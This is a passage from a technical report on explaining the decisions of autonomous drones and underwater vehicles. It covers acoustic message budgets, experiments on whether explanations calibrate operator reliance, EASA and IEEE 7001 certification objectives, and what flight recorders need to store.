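While the AUV is submerged, its explanation has to fit through the acoustic link. The small AUVs described earlier send 30 bytes every four seconds. In plain text, that is enough for "Obstacle 9 m ahead, going left", which is exactly 30 characters. Numerical codes hold more:

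| Content | Bits |
|---|---|
| Time, to the second | 17 |
| Position along and across the line | 32 |
| Depth | 12 |
| Behaviour, from a list of 8 | 3 |
| Cause, from a list of 64 | 6 |
| Reason for rejecting the alternative, from a list of 64 | 6 |
| Range and bearing of the obstacle | 16 |
| Detector's confidence | 7 |
| Number of the matching log entry | 24 |
| Total | 123 |

That fits in 16 bytes and leaves room for five Shapley values at one byte each. Winikoff's contrastive questions suit such a link because answering them takes only the few reasons why the vehicle chose one action over another. But a list of causes covers only what engineers thought of before the dive, so it needs a code for "none of these". Without one, the software will have to report the closest wrong cause when the real one isn't listed.

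A saliency map with one byte per pixel for a 224 × 224 image would take 80 seconds to send at 5 kbit/s and nearly two hours at 60 bit/s. A coarse map, with 64 squares and four levels of importance, would fit in 16 bytes. But without the image, the operator would learn only that the detector had responded to something in, for example, the lower left.

Celi and colleagues suggest that a language model on the vehicle, with no control over it, could help choose the most useful information to send. Letting the model select log entries would be safer than letting it write a summary. A poor selection would only waste a message, whereas a summary that invented a cause could lead the crew to abort a good mission.

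Engineers have to wait until the AUV is recovered to examine the sonar image, use LIME, and run full counterfactual simulations and most faithfulness tests. They can do these things only if the AUV saved the right data. It should keep the raw sensor readings from before and after each unplanned turn, along with the software version and settings, so that engineers can replay the decision. Two minutes of one-megabyte images at five a second take 600 MB, which is little for a vehicle with modern storage. The delivery drone could send much of this data during the flight.

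If an AUV never comes back, its messages are the only explanation anyone will have. When Autosub2 was lost, a one-byte code sent at the start of any abort might have shown whether the vehicle had aborted or lost power, if the modem still worked and the ship was within range.

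## Do explanations help operators rely on a vehicle when they should?

A faithful explanation helps an operator only if it improves her decisions. In most experiments, explanations have made people more willing to accept correct advice but have done much less to help them reject wrong advice. Nearly all of these experiments were simulations, and many of the participants were students.

### Calibrated trust

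In 2004, the human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See described trust as calibrated when it matches what an automated system can do. They also asked how closely trust follows changes in the system's ability from one situation to another.

Suppose the pipeline detector's damage reports are correct 90% of the time in clear water and 50% of the time in silt, and three quarters of the reports come from clear water. An analyst who gives every report an 80% chance of being right is correct on average, but she trusts the clear-water reports too little and the silt reports too much. If she can judge any image correctly 70% of the time on her own, she should accept the clear-water reports and judge the silt images herself. She would then be right 85% of the time, compared with 80% if she accepted every report and 70% if she ignored them all. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her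 tell the two kinds of report apart.

Her overall accuracy is

A = rh + (1 − r)c,

where r is the share of advice that is correct, h is the share of correct advice she accepts and c is the share of wrong advice she rejects. Over-reliance lowers c and disuse lowers h.

A questionnaire about trust doesn't measure whether operators rely on a vehicle when they should. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) argues that designers should try to calibrate people's behaviour, because people rate their own trust inconsistently and may feel different levels of trust while acting in the same way. It cites an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance raised people's reported trust, but their use of the system did not reflect the increase. A busy operator may accept advice she doubts because she has no time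 to check it, so behaviour is an imperfect measure of trust too, but it affects outcomes such as whether a drone hits a wire.

### Drone intrusion alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, measured behaviour directly. They had 57 participants, in three equal groups, audit a model that uses network traffic and flight data to detect cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the model's verdict. Another had a dashboard with charts, the contribution of each input, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could ask questions in ordinary language, and a large language model ran the same explanation methods and summarised the results. All the participants had experience with AI but were not necessarily drone operators.

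Each participant judged the same 20 alerts, first without the interface and then with it. The researchers chose 14 alerts on which the model was right and six on which it was wrong, and they made sure that its stated confidence did not reveal which were which. The last two columns of the table concern the statistical tests.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation | Reported H | H estimated from the averages |
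|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgements that were correct | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Final judgements that agreed with the model | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 33.7 | 9.0 |
| Switched to the model's verdict after first disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 19.1 | 5.3 |
| Corrected a wrong first judgement when the model was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the model was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 38.3 | 10.5 |

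Both interfaces improved accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 14 out of 20, or 0.70. The conversation group scored barely higher than that baseline, and the dashboard group beat it by less than one alert.

If each judgement was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the first two rows imply that the group without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. The dashboard group accepted 13.0 and 4.2, and the conversation group 13.0 and 4.8. The gain therefore came from a higher h, while c stayed the same with the dashboard and fell slightly with the conversation. The change in c is milder than the fall in the last row, which covers only cases where the participant was right at first. Some participants may have abandoned a correct judgement while others used the explanation to find an error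 they had missed.

This was hard to see in the questionnaires. Average trust was 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chat interface, and participants rated the chat interface slightly more useful, so a designer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen it.

The reported p-values need caution. Nguyen and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking all the participants' scores. Its statistic, H, is approximately

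H ≈ (N − 1) × (variation between groups ÷ total variation),

where N is 57 here. The match is exact for ranks and approximate for the published averages and spreads. Accuracy fits well, but the other four reported values are 3.6 to 8 times too large for 57 independent people. One possible cause is that the analysis counted several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

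For three groups, p is about e^(−H/2). With the estimated values, the fall in how often participants kept correct judgements is still convincing (p about 0.005), and so is the rise in agreement (p about 0.01). The improvement in correcting wrong judgements could easily be chance (p about 0.5). It is also uncertain whether the chat interface was worse than the dashboard, because the gap between 0.29 and 0.11 is only about 1.5 standard errors.

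### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Earlier experiments on managing several uncrewed vehicles were more encouraging. In these, a program recommended which vehicles to send on a mission, and researchers varied its transparency (how much of its reasoning the display showed). In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) gave each participant eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the program's advice was wrong on three of every eight. Performance and reported trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

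Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, had participants defend a base with a team of vehicles. The simplest display showed a map and the routes a program proposed. A second added the program's reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties in its plan. With more information, participants performed better and calibrated their trust better. Their workload did not rise significantly, but they took longer to respond.

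Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) measured h and c separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They gave 131 students 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles. A program advised the students which to choose, and its advice was right 75% of the time. The simpler display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller one also showed how it had calculated each score. If the program had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful participant could find the error by comparing the graph with the map.

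Among participants who saw no confidence rating, h rose from 0.85 to 0.91 with the fuller display, but c rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 82% to 86.5%. Correct decisions were about a second faster, trust was higher and workload was slightly lower. The students had scored about 83% on their own during practice, so with the fuller display they and the program together did better than either alone, though practice may explain some of that gain.

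Participants still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. The formula for accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but accepting a dangerous landing spot is far worse than rejecting a safe one. An explanation that raises h without changing c can therefore improve accuracy without preventing the most serious accidents.

Transparency can also do harm. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency led people to accept more wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from correct advice. Still, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, about half of them military, and finds that transparency generally helped, though the benefit varied with the task and the kind of automation.

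*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on operating an industrial plant. Transparency helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the experiments found no such benefit when it carried out whole procedures. A drone or AUV that runs its own mission is closer to the whole-procedure case.

### Operators of AUVs and autonomous ships

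Studies with AUV operators are rare, and the best known measured understanding more than reliance. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University built MIRIAM, a chat interface that lets an operator ask what a vehicle is doing and how its mission is going. In 2018, David Robb and colleagues reported evidence that chat combined with a visual display helped people keep track of the vehicle. The same year, Francisco Chiyah Garcia and colleagues asked an expert to explain an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, used the account to write explanations with different amounts of detail, and tested them online with operators. The best explanations listed several possible reasons in few words, which would suit a 30-byte acoustic message.

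Knowing the possible reasons for a vehicle's turn should help operators judge it, but these studies do not show how often they would override a vehicle that was wrong. In the intrusion study, the conversation group rated its own understanding slightly higher than the dashboard group did, but made no better decisions.

Research on autonomous ships has found a similar gap. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and concludes that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust. The effect on trust also depends on how reliable and predictable the system is and on what operators learned in training. Many published guidelines for improving trust rest on subjective experience, and little evidence comes from ships in service.

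Zhang and colleagues find that operators' unsafe actions cluster in emergencies and around when a person takes over from the ship. The operator may take over too late, unnecessarily or not at all. Under one proposal, one person would supervise six ships in quiet waters, spending ten minutes on each every hour. Each ship would go unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, and when an alarm sounded, the operator would have to understand the situation before any explanation of the ship's latest decision made sense.

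### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from how often the automation is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of trials how reliable the advice would be. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they knew the system was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that participants who expected the advice to be right did not examine the display closely enough.

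Useful vehicles should make far fewer errors than the systems in these experiments. If a detector is wrong once in 1,000 reports, an analyst who reads 20 reports a day will see an error about once every 50 working days. She has little reason to study each explanation. An experiment in which a quarter of the advice is wrong probably overestimates how carefully she will read them.

People also need something to check the explanation against. The students could compare the program's graph with a map the program had not drawn. Someone reading a written summary of an alert has no reason to doubt it unless she goes back to the traffic data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may have hidden the model's uncertainty in this way. An AUV operator who receives "obstacle 9 m ahead" without the sonar image can't check it, so the explanation can only make her more or less willing to believe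 it.

Even a checkable explanation takes time to use. The students took about 11 seconds to reach a correct decision with the fuller display. In 11 seconds, a delivery drone cruising at 33 m/s would cover more than 350 m, nearly three times the distance in which it has to detect and avoid an obstacle. No explanation can help a remote operator avoid an obstacle that close. She may have time to use one when a drone hovering over a garden needs her approval for a landing spot, or when she is deciding whether to ground the other drones after a crash.

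Expertise probably also matters, but these studies provide little evidence of how. If the detector reported an anode as damage, a pipeline inspector would recognise the mistake, but a student with the same heat map might not. Experience with AI is a poor substitute for inspection expertise, because knowing how a Shapley value works does not help anyone recognise a corroded weld.

A vehicle can also give a wrong explanation for a correct action, and an operator who notices may start to ignore a good system. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) found that a self-driving car's explanation errors affected riders' trust differently depending on the driving situation. A mistaken reason for slowing on an empty road may matter less to a rider than the same mistake in heavy traffic.

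### Showing uncertainty

A vehicle could display a confidence level with its advice so that operators can check the doubtful cases and accept the rest, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit when they tested such labels with students. About half of the students saw advice labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and the others saw no labels. Advice with the lower label was right 60% of the time, and advice with the higher label 90%. Students who saw the labels relied more on the highly confident advice, accepting more of it when it was right (0.91 against 0.87) but rejecting less of it when it was wrong (0.64 against 0.74).

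They could have gained something from a simple rule. Half of the missions had each label, and these students had scored about 82% on their own in practice. By working out the "somewhat" cases alone and accepting all the "highly" ones, they could have scored about

0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.86,

assuming the "somewhat" cases were no harder than the practice ones. With the labels and the simpler display, they scored 83%. Teaching operators what to do at each level of confidence may therefore help more than the label itself.

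In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, displaying a system's current confidence made pilots less likely to follow its wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. However, pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

Some researchers have been wary of showing uncertainty because people may like the system less. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) warns that it could harm usability and trust, and *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty to a display did not raise trust any further. Lower trust is a problem only if the system deserves more. A more serious objection is that a detector may give a high score when it mistakes a cable for the pipe, and displaying that score would then encourage the operator to accept the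 mistake.

### First judgements and deliberate friction

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see any advice, so that they have a reason to notice a disagreement. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants gave a first judgement on every alert, but those who then saw an explanation still abandoned most of their correct judgements when the model was wrong. Every group gave a first judgement, so the study cannot show whether the results would have been worse without one. It does suggest that a first judgement is weak protection against wrong advice when a persuasive explanation follows.

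Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger version but have not tested it. When the model's confidence is low, the operator would have to match its claim to a specific trend in the charts before she could approve a response. This makes blind agreement slower than checking. But if a monitor raises 360 false alarms in a ten-hour dive, as in the earlier example, and each check takes 30 seconds, the operator will spend three hours on false alarms alone. She would soon learn to click on any trend the software accepts.

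Even if first judgements do not change anyone's mind, a survey company can also record them with the final decision and what turned out to be true, and use these records to estimate h and c for its own analysts.

### Training on failures

Ordinary training can make over-reliance worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 82.5% of cadets and two thirds of experienced navigators reported only slight trust in the systems. Despite these cautious answers, many of them went on trusting compromised systems, partly because they rarely questioned a set-up that an instructor had prepared.

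Telling people that a system makes mistakes is not enough either. Tatasciore and colleagues warned the students in their study that the program was only reasonably reliable and told them after every mission whether it had been right. The students still accepted more than a quarter of the program's wrong advice.

Operators probably need to practise on failures that resemble the real ones, and to keep encountering them at work. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A survey company could similarly plant known errors in the reports its analysts review, such as an anode labelled as a dent or a real crack with its label removed. It would have to correct these errors before sending the report to the pipeline operator. If an analyst found 73% of 50 planted errors, her true rate would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The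 company would need a few hundred planted errors to tell a careful analyst from an average one.

Planted errors measure analysts' alertness only to the kinds of mistake the company thought of. They also take time, and too many would make analysts distrust a good detector.

### When the AUV is out of contact

These remedies assume that someone is there to accept or reject the advice. While the pipeline AUV is submerged, the operator's only decision may be whether to abort. A brief explanation can help her decide. If the vehicle reports that it has stopped because of silt, she can let it wait instead of ending a good mission.

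The operator still has to do most of her oversight before launch, when she decides how the vehicle should behave on its own. She can set the minimum visibility for camera-guided work, the faults that should make the vehicle surface, and how long it should search for a buried pipe. At this stage, she needs explanations of what the vehicle would do in situations it has not yet met. The developer could show her 20 recorded or simulated situations, ask her to predict the vehicle's response to each, and then show her what it did. If she expects the vehicle to surface after losing sight of the pipe, but it keeps moving for two minutes, she should learn this before launch.

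After the vehicle is recovered, an analyst has the full images and hours to study them. Like the participants in the intrusion study, she reviews events that are already over, so the study's warning about fluent explanations applies more directly to her than to the operator of a moving drone. She can reduce the risk by judging a sample of images before she sees the detector's labels.

Explanations do little to help an operator find damage that the detector missed. A heat map can accompany each reported dent, but nobody asks for an explanation when the detector finds nothing. If she checks 300 random images without a report and finds no missed damage, she can be 95% confident only that no more than 1% of such images show missed damage, which could still be up to 360 images in a ten-hour dive. She would do better to check the stretches where the water was silty or the camera and sonar disagreed.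 If she finds any missed damage there, she can send the AUV back to inspect that stretch again, but she cannot undo a collision with the pipe.

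## Does certification need explanations?

Certifiers decide whether a learned component is fit for use, so explanations matter to them only if they improve that decision. EASA's draft guidance makes explanations part of approval. The draft industry standard, ED-324, instead relies on measured performance and limits on where developers may use learned components.

### EASA's explainability objectives

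Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper has 19 objectives for explainability, nine for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators and ten for users.

| Audience | Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, certifiers, investigators | EXP-01, 02 | List who needs explanations and what each of them needs |
| | EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs |
| | EXP-04 | Provide a confidence level with the component's output |
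| | EXP-05 to 07 | Monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within stated limits |
| | EXP-08, 09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards |
| Users | EXP-10 to 12 | Decide which outputs need explaining, and explain them clearly enough for the user to judge the decision |
| | EXP-13, 14 | Fit the amount of detail to the task and the user's expertise, and let her adjust it where the system allows |
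| | EXP-15, 16 | Choose the right moment, and give more detail on request |
| | EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid |
| | EXP-18, 19 | Train the user to handle the monitors' warnings, and warn her of unsafe conditions in time |

The objectives for engineers and investigators apply at every AI level, and how strictly they apply depends mainly on how much harm a failure could cause. EASA will at first accept learned components only at design assurance level C or below, so even a good explanation will not make them acceptable for the most critical uses.

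The objectives for users depend more on the AI level. A display that only highlights other aircraft needs no explanation beyond what existing cockpit rules require. A system that recommends a diversion airport has to give the pilot reasons, because she makes the choice. The need for explanation grows when the system acts as a member of the crew. EASA expects a supervisor who oversees several drones and intervenes only occasionally to need enough information to override one of them. A drone that flies without a supervisor has no user who needs an explanation, but investigators will still need its records.

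Six of the nine objectives for engineers and investigators concern confidence, monitoring or recording, so a developer could meet them without producing saliency maps. For the other three, EASA leaves the choice of method open and mentions saliency maps only as an example. It expects the methods to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, reveal remaining bias and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. Saliency maps are poorly suited to the last of these because each one covers a single image.

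EXP-17 is the objective that should exclude false explanations, but in Issue 02 it is one sentence with no suggested means of compliance. EASA gives much more advice on making an explanation relevant, such as by including the system's goal, its data sources and the weight of each factor. An explanation could contain all of these and still be false. Developers could use the deletion and randomisation tests described earlier, but the guidance sets no pass mark for them.

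EASA also suggests that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail. But people often accepted wrong advice in the operator experiments, and a user who trusts too readily would have the least information to check. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's François Triboulet described the aim of explainability as maintaining the trust of everyone involved. That aim is wrong for a detector that deserves less trust. The Concept Paper itself acknowledges that a warning about a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more.

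EASA's advice on when to explain is more practical. If a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision during an emergency. The user has to rely on her training and can read the explanation later.

### What has changed since Issue 02

EASA is basing its rulemaking on Issue 02, so NPA 2025-07 keeps its general approach. EASA told Halldale that explainability should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely, and that organisations will have to keep traceable records for investigations. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, indicate some reorganisation. Over-reliance moves from ethics to human factors, which makes sense because developers can measure it in experiments with users. The duty to tell users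 that they are dealing with AI appears to move to explainability. The slides are in shorthand, so the exact wording may differ.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's guidance also covers remote users. A remote supervisor may have been watching other drones when an alert arrives, so she needs to know what has happened as well as why. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. That is sensible, but developers must still negotiate how much explanation is enough.

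SAE International and EUROCAE also recognise that people cannot directly understand the design of a complex learned model. Their draft addresses this by setting performance thresholds and limits on use. It leaves out human factors, which would largely cover explanations for users.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap does not include explainability among its guiding principles and has no list of objectives comparable to EASA's. However, it advises against describing AI as a person, which affects how developers should word explanations. "Detector reported a wire at 12 m" is better than "I saw a wire and decided to stop", because the second makes the drone sound responsible for the decision.

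### The case for explanations as evidence

Suppose a developer trains a runway detector on flights made on sunny afternoons, when a row of hangars casts a shadow along the runway's edge. The detector learns to find the shadow, and it scores 99% on test images from other sunny afternoons because they contain the same shadow. A saliency map that marks the shadow could reveal the fault before the aircraft flies on a cloudy day, when the shadow is absent.

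In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a fault of this kind in an image classifier, which recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The test photographs had the same tag, so the classifier's score did not reveal the problem.

In conventional software, an inspector would look for such a fault by tracing each requirement to the code. This fails for learned components because the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", according to a report by EASA and Daedalean quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). An explanation can restore a little of the inspector's ability to find faults. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares using an explanation to inspecting a structure, which can reveal a weakness that past performance does not. It proposes checking explanations against physical laws, so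 that certifiers do not have to rely on whether a map looks plausible.

John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, and his colleagues have studied how such evidence fits into a safety case. In a 2022 paper led by Yan Jia, they used explanation methods to produce evidence about a model that advises when to take hospital patients off a ventilator, and showed where that evidence belonged in the safety argument. They concluded that the methods were valuable but not enough to assure safety on their own. In a 2021 paper, McDermid and colleagues had argued that explanations of a model also have to be linked to explanations of the human decisions behind it. For the runway detector, a certifier should also ask why the developer flew only on sunny afternoons.

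The European pilots' association is stricter. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Developers can track a neural network by recording its inputs and outputs, but if the association also requires people to understand the processing in between, that requirement would rule out most camera-based detectors.

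### The case for performance and architecture

Explaining a drone's behavior doesn't change whether it hits a wire. Examiners approve human pilots mainly by testing their knowledge and watching them fly, without examining how their brains reach decisions. If a detector performs well across its whole operational design domain, and an independent monitor can stop the vehicle when the detector fails, a heat map of the image regions that influenced the detector adds little to the safety claim. It may also do harm, because a certifier who sees the runway neatly outlined may ask for fewer tests.

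Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in 2021. They warned that current explanation methods offer false hope to doctors who want reassurance about an individual decision, and recommended thorough validation instead.

The table uses invented figures to show how weak the evidence from a reassuring map can be. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the runway detector relies on shadows. A sound detector produces a map centred on the runway 95% of the time. One that relies on shadows does so 80% of the time, because the mapping method tends to highlight any strong edge. The table also includes a test on cloudy days, which a sound detector passes 95% of the time and a shadow-based one 5% of the time.

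| Result | Chance that the detector relies on shadows |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% |
| The map marks the runway | 8.6% |
| The map marks the shadow | 31% |
| The detector passes the cloudy-day test | 0.6% |

A good-looking map barely changes the certifier's opinion, but a bad one gives her a strong reason to investigate. The cloudy-day test supports approval far better, but someone has to think of it first, and the map is useful mainly because it can suggest which test to run.

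The two positions therefore differ mostly on how complete the tests are. *Explainable AI* concedes that a model that never failed would not need explaining. Heat maps would also be unnecessary if a developer could list every condition that matters. No developer can be sure of such a list for a suburban street or a silted pipeline, so explanations are worth using to look for gaps. They are most useful for failures that no monitor can catch. For example, an echo sounder can stop the AUV before it hits the pipe, but it cannot reveal that the detector has missed a dent.

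### Decisions that explanations changed

Explanations have led engineers to change their models during development. For example, they led Basha and Nambiar to retrain their sonar classifier, but it is unclear whether that change would prevent any errors at sea.

A medical project in the 1990s is closer to a certification decision. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but sending those patients home because the model rated them low-risk could have killed them. The researchers could not tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they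 used a less accurate but simpler model with patients. An explanation of one model thus gave them a reason to reject another.

The role of explanations in aviation approvals is harder to judge. Public accounts of Embraer's runway warning system do not even make clear what its learned part does, so outsiders cannot tell whether an explanation affected the approval decision.

A road accident investigation is a clearer example. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent found in the recorded data that the taxi's software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. The cameras had captured her legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Cruise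 recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to collisions. This explanation came from logs and knowledge of the design, without needing a heat map. Similarly, recorded lidar readings explained why the two MK30s at Pendleton shut down their motors.

### What a recorder has to store

EASA expects recording to start by the time the AI system begins operating and to continue until it stops. It distinguishes three uses for the data. The operator looks for unsafe use, the developer looks for changes such as inputs drifting away from the training data, and official investigators reconstruct accidents to prevent more of them. Only investigators need a memory that survives a crash, and EASA calls for that memory to hold data for long periods without power. It also calls for tools that convert the data into a form people can read.

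The record should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find any unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication between the system and its user broke down. If a delivery drone hits a cable, the record should include at least the following.

| Recorded data | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|
| The detector's outputs and confidence, with times | Whether it reported the cable |
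| The planner's inputs and commands | Whether the planner ignored a report |
| The images exactly as the network received them | Whether the network misses the cable again, and what change would make it report it |
| The software version and settings | Which network to rerun |
| The monitors' readings and alarms | Whether the drone was outside its intended conditions |
| Messages to and from the remote operator | What she knew, and when |

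The detector's outputs take much less storage than its images. If it processes 30 images a second and reports up to 50 objects in each, with six 4-byte numbers per object, a 15-minute flight produces up to about 32 MB of outputs. At one megabyte each, the images would take 27 GB for the whole flight, or 3.6 GB for the last two minutes. A developer could keep all the outputs and only the latest images, but should also save the images around any alarm earlier in the flight.

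Compressing the images would save space but could destroy the evidence. A thin cable may cover only a fraction of a pixel, and ordinary video compression discards faint details. Investigators who reran the detector on compressed images would not know whether it had missed the cable or the compression had removed it. They also need the original outputs, because a different processor may round numbers differently and change a borderline result. If the rerun does not reproduce the recorded output, an explanation based on the rerun may describe a different decision from the original one.

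The recorder can store a version number instead of the network itself if the developer has archived every version. EASA's configuration management objective covers archiving and reproducibility. A language model used as a planner needs a fuller record, including its exact instructions, the data it received and any random choices, because the same request can produce different plans.

EASA's advice on retaining data without power would suit AUVs well, although its guidance does not apply to them. Autosub3, for example, was caught in a fishing net for several weeks, long enough for a battery to run down.

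### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary transparency standard for autonomous systems, including underwater and aerial vehicles. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A developer can use the levels to specify how transparent a new vehicle should be or to assess an existing one. The standard does not set the level a particular drone or AUV must reach, so a customer or regulator has to choose it.

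Alan Winfield and colleagues, who helped write the standard, described a draft of it in 2021. For users, level 1 requires accessible documentation. At level 3, users can ask why the system just did something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 4 would suit the AUV's operator before a launch, when she has to decide how the vehicle should respond to silt or a lost pipe. For investigators, the levels concern how much the system records and how easily investigators can use those records.

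Winfield and colleagues' definition of transparency requires information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. A fluent but false explanation of why a vehicle turned should therefore not count as transparent, though developers still need a way to detect one. The levels also measure transparency separately from safety, so a drone that often hit wires could score highly if it recorded and explained every collision.

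IEEE 7001 includes two groups that EASA's list of audiences does not name: lawyers and expert witnesses, and the public and bystanders. The owner of the garage damaged in the Huntington Woods crash would count as a bystander under the standard, rather than a user or an investigator. The standard has a separate scale for what bystanders should be able to find out about the drone.
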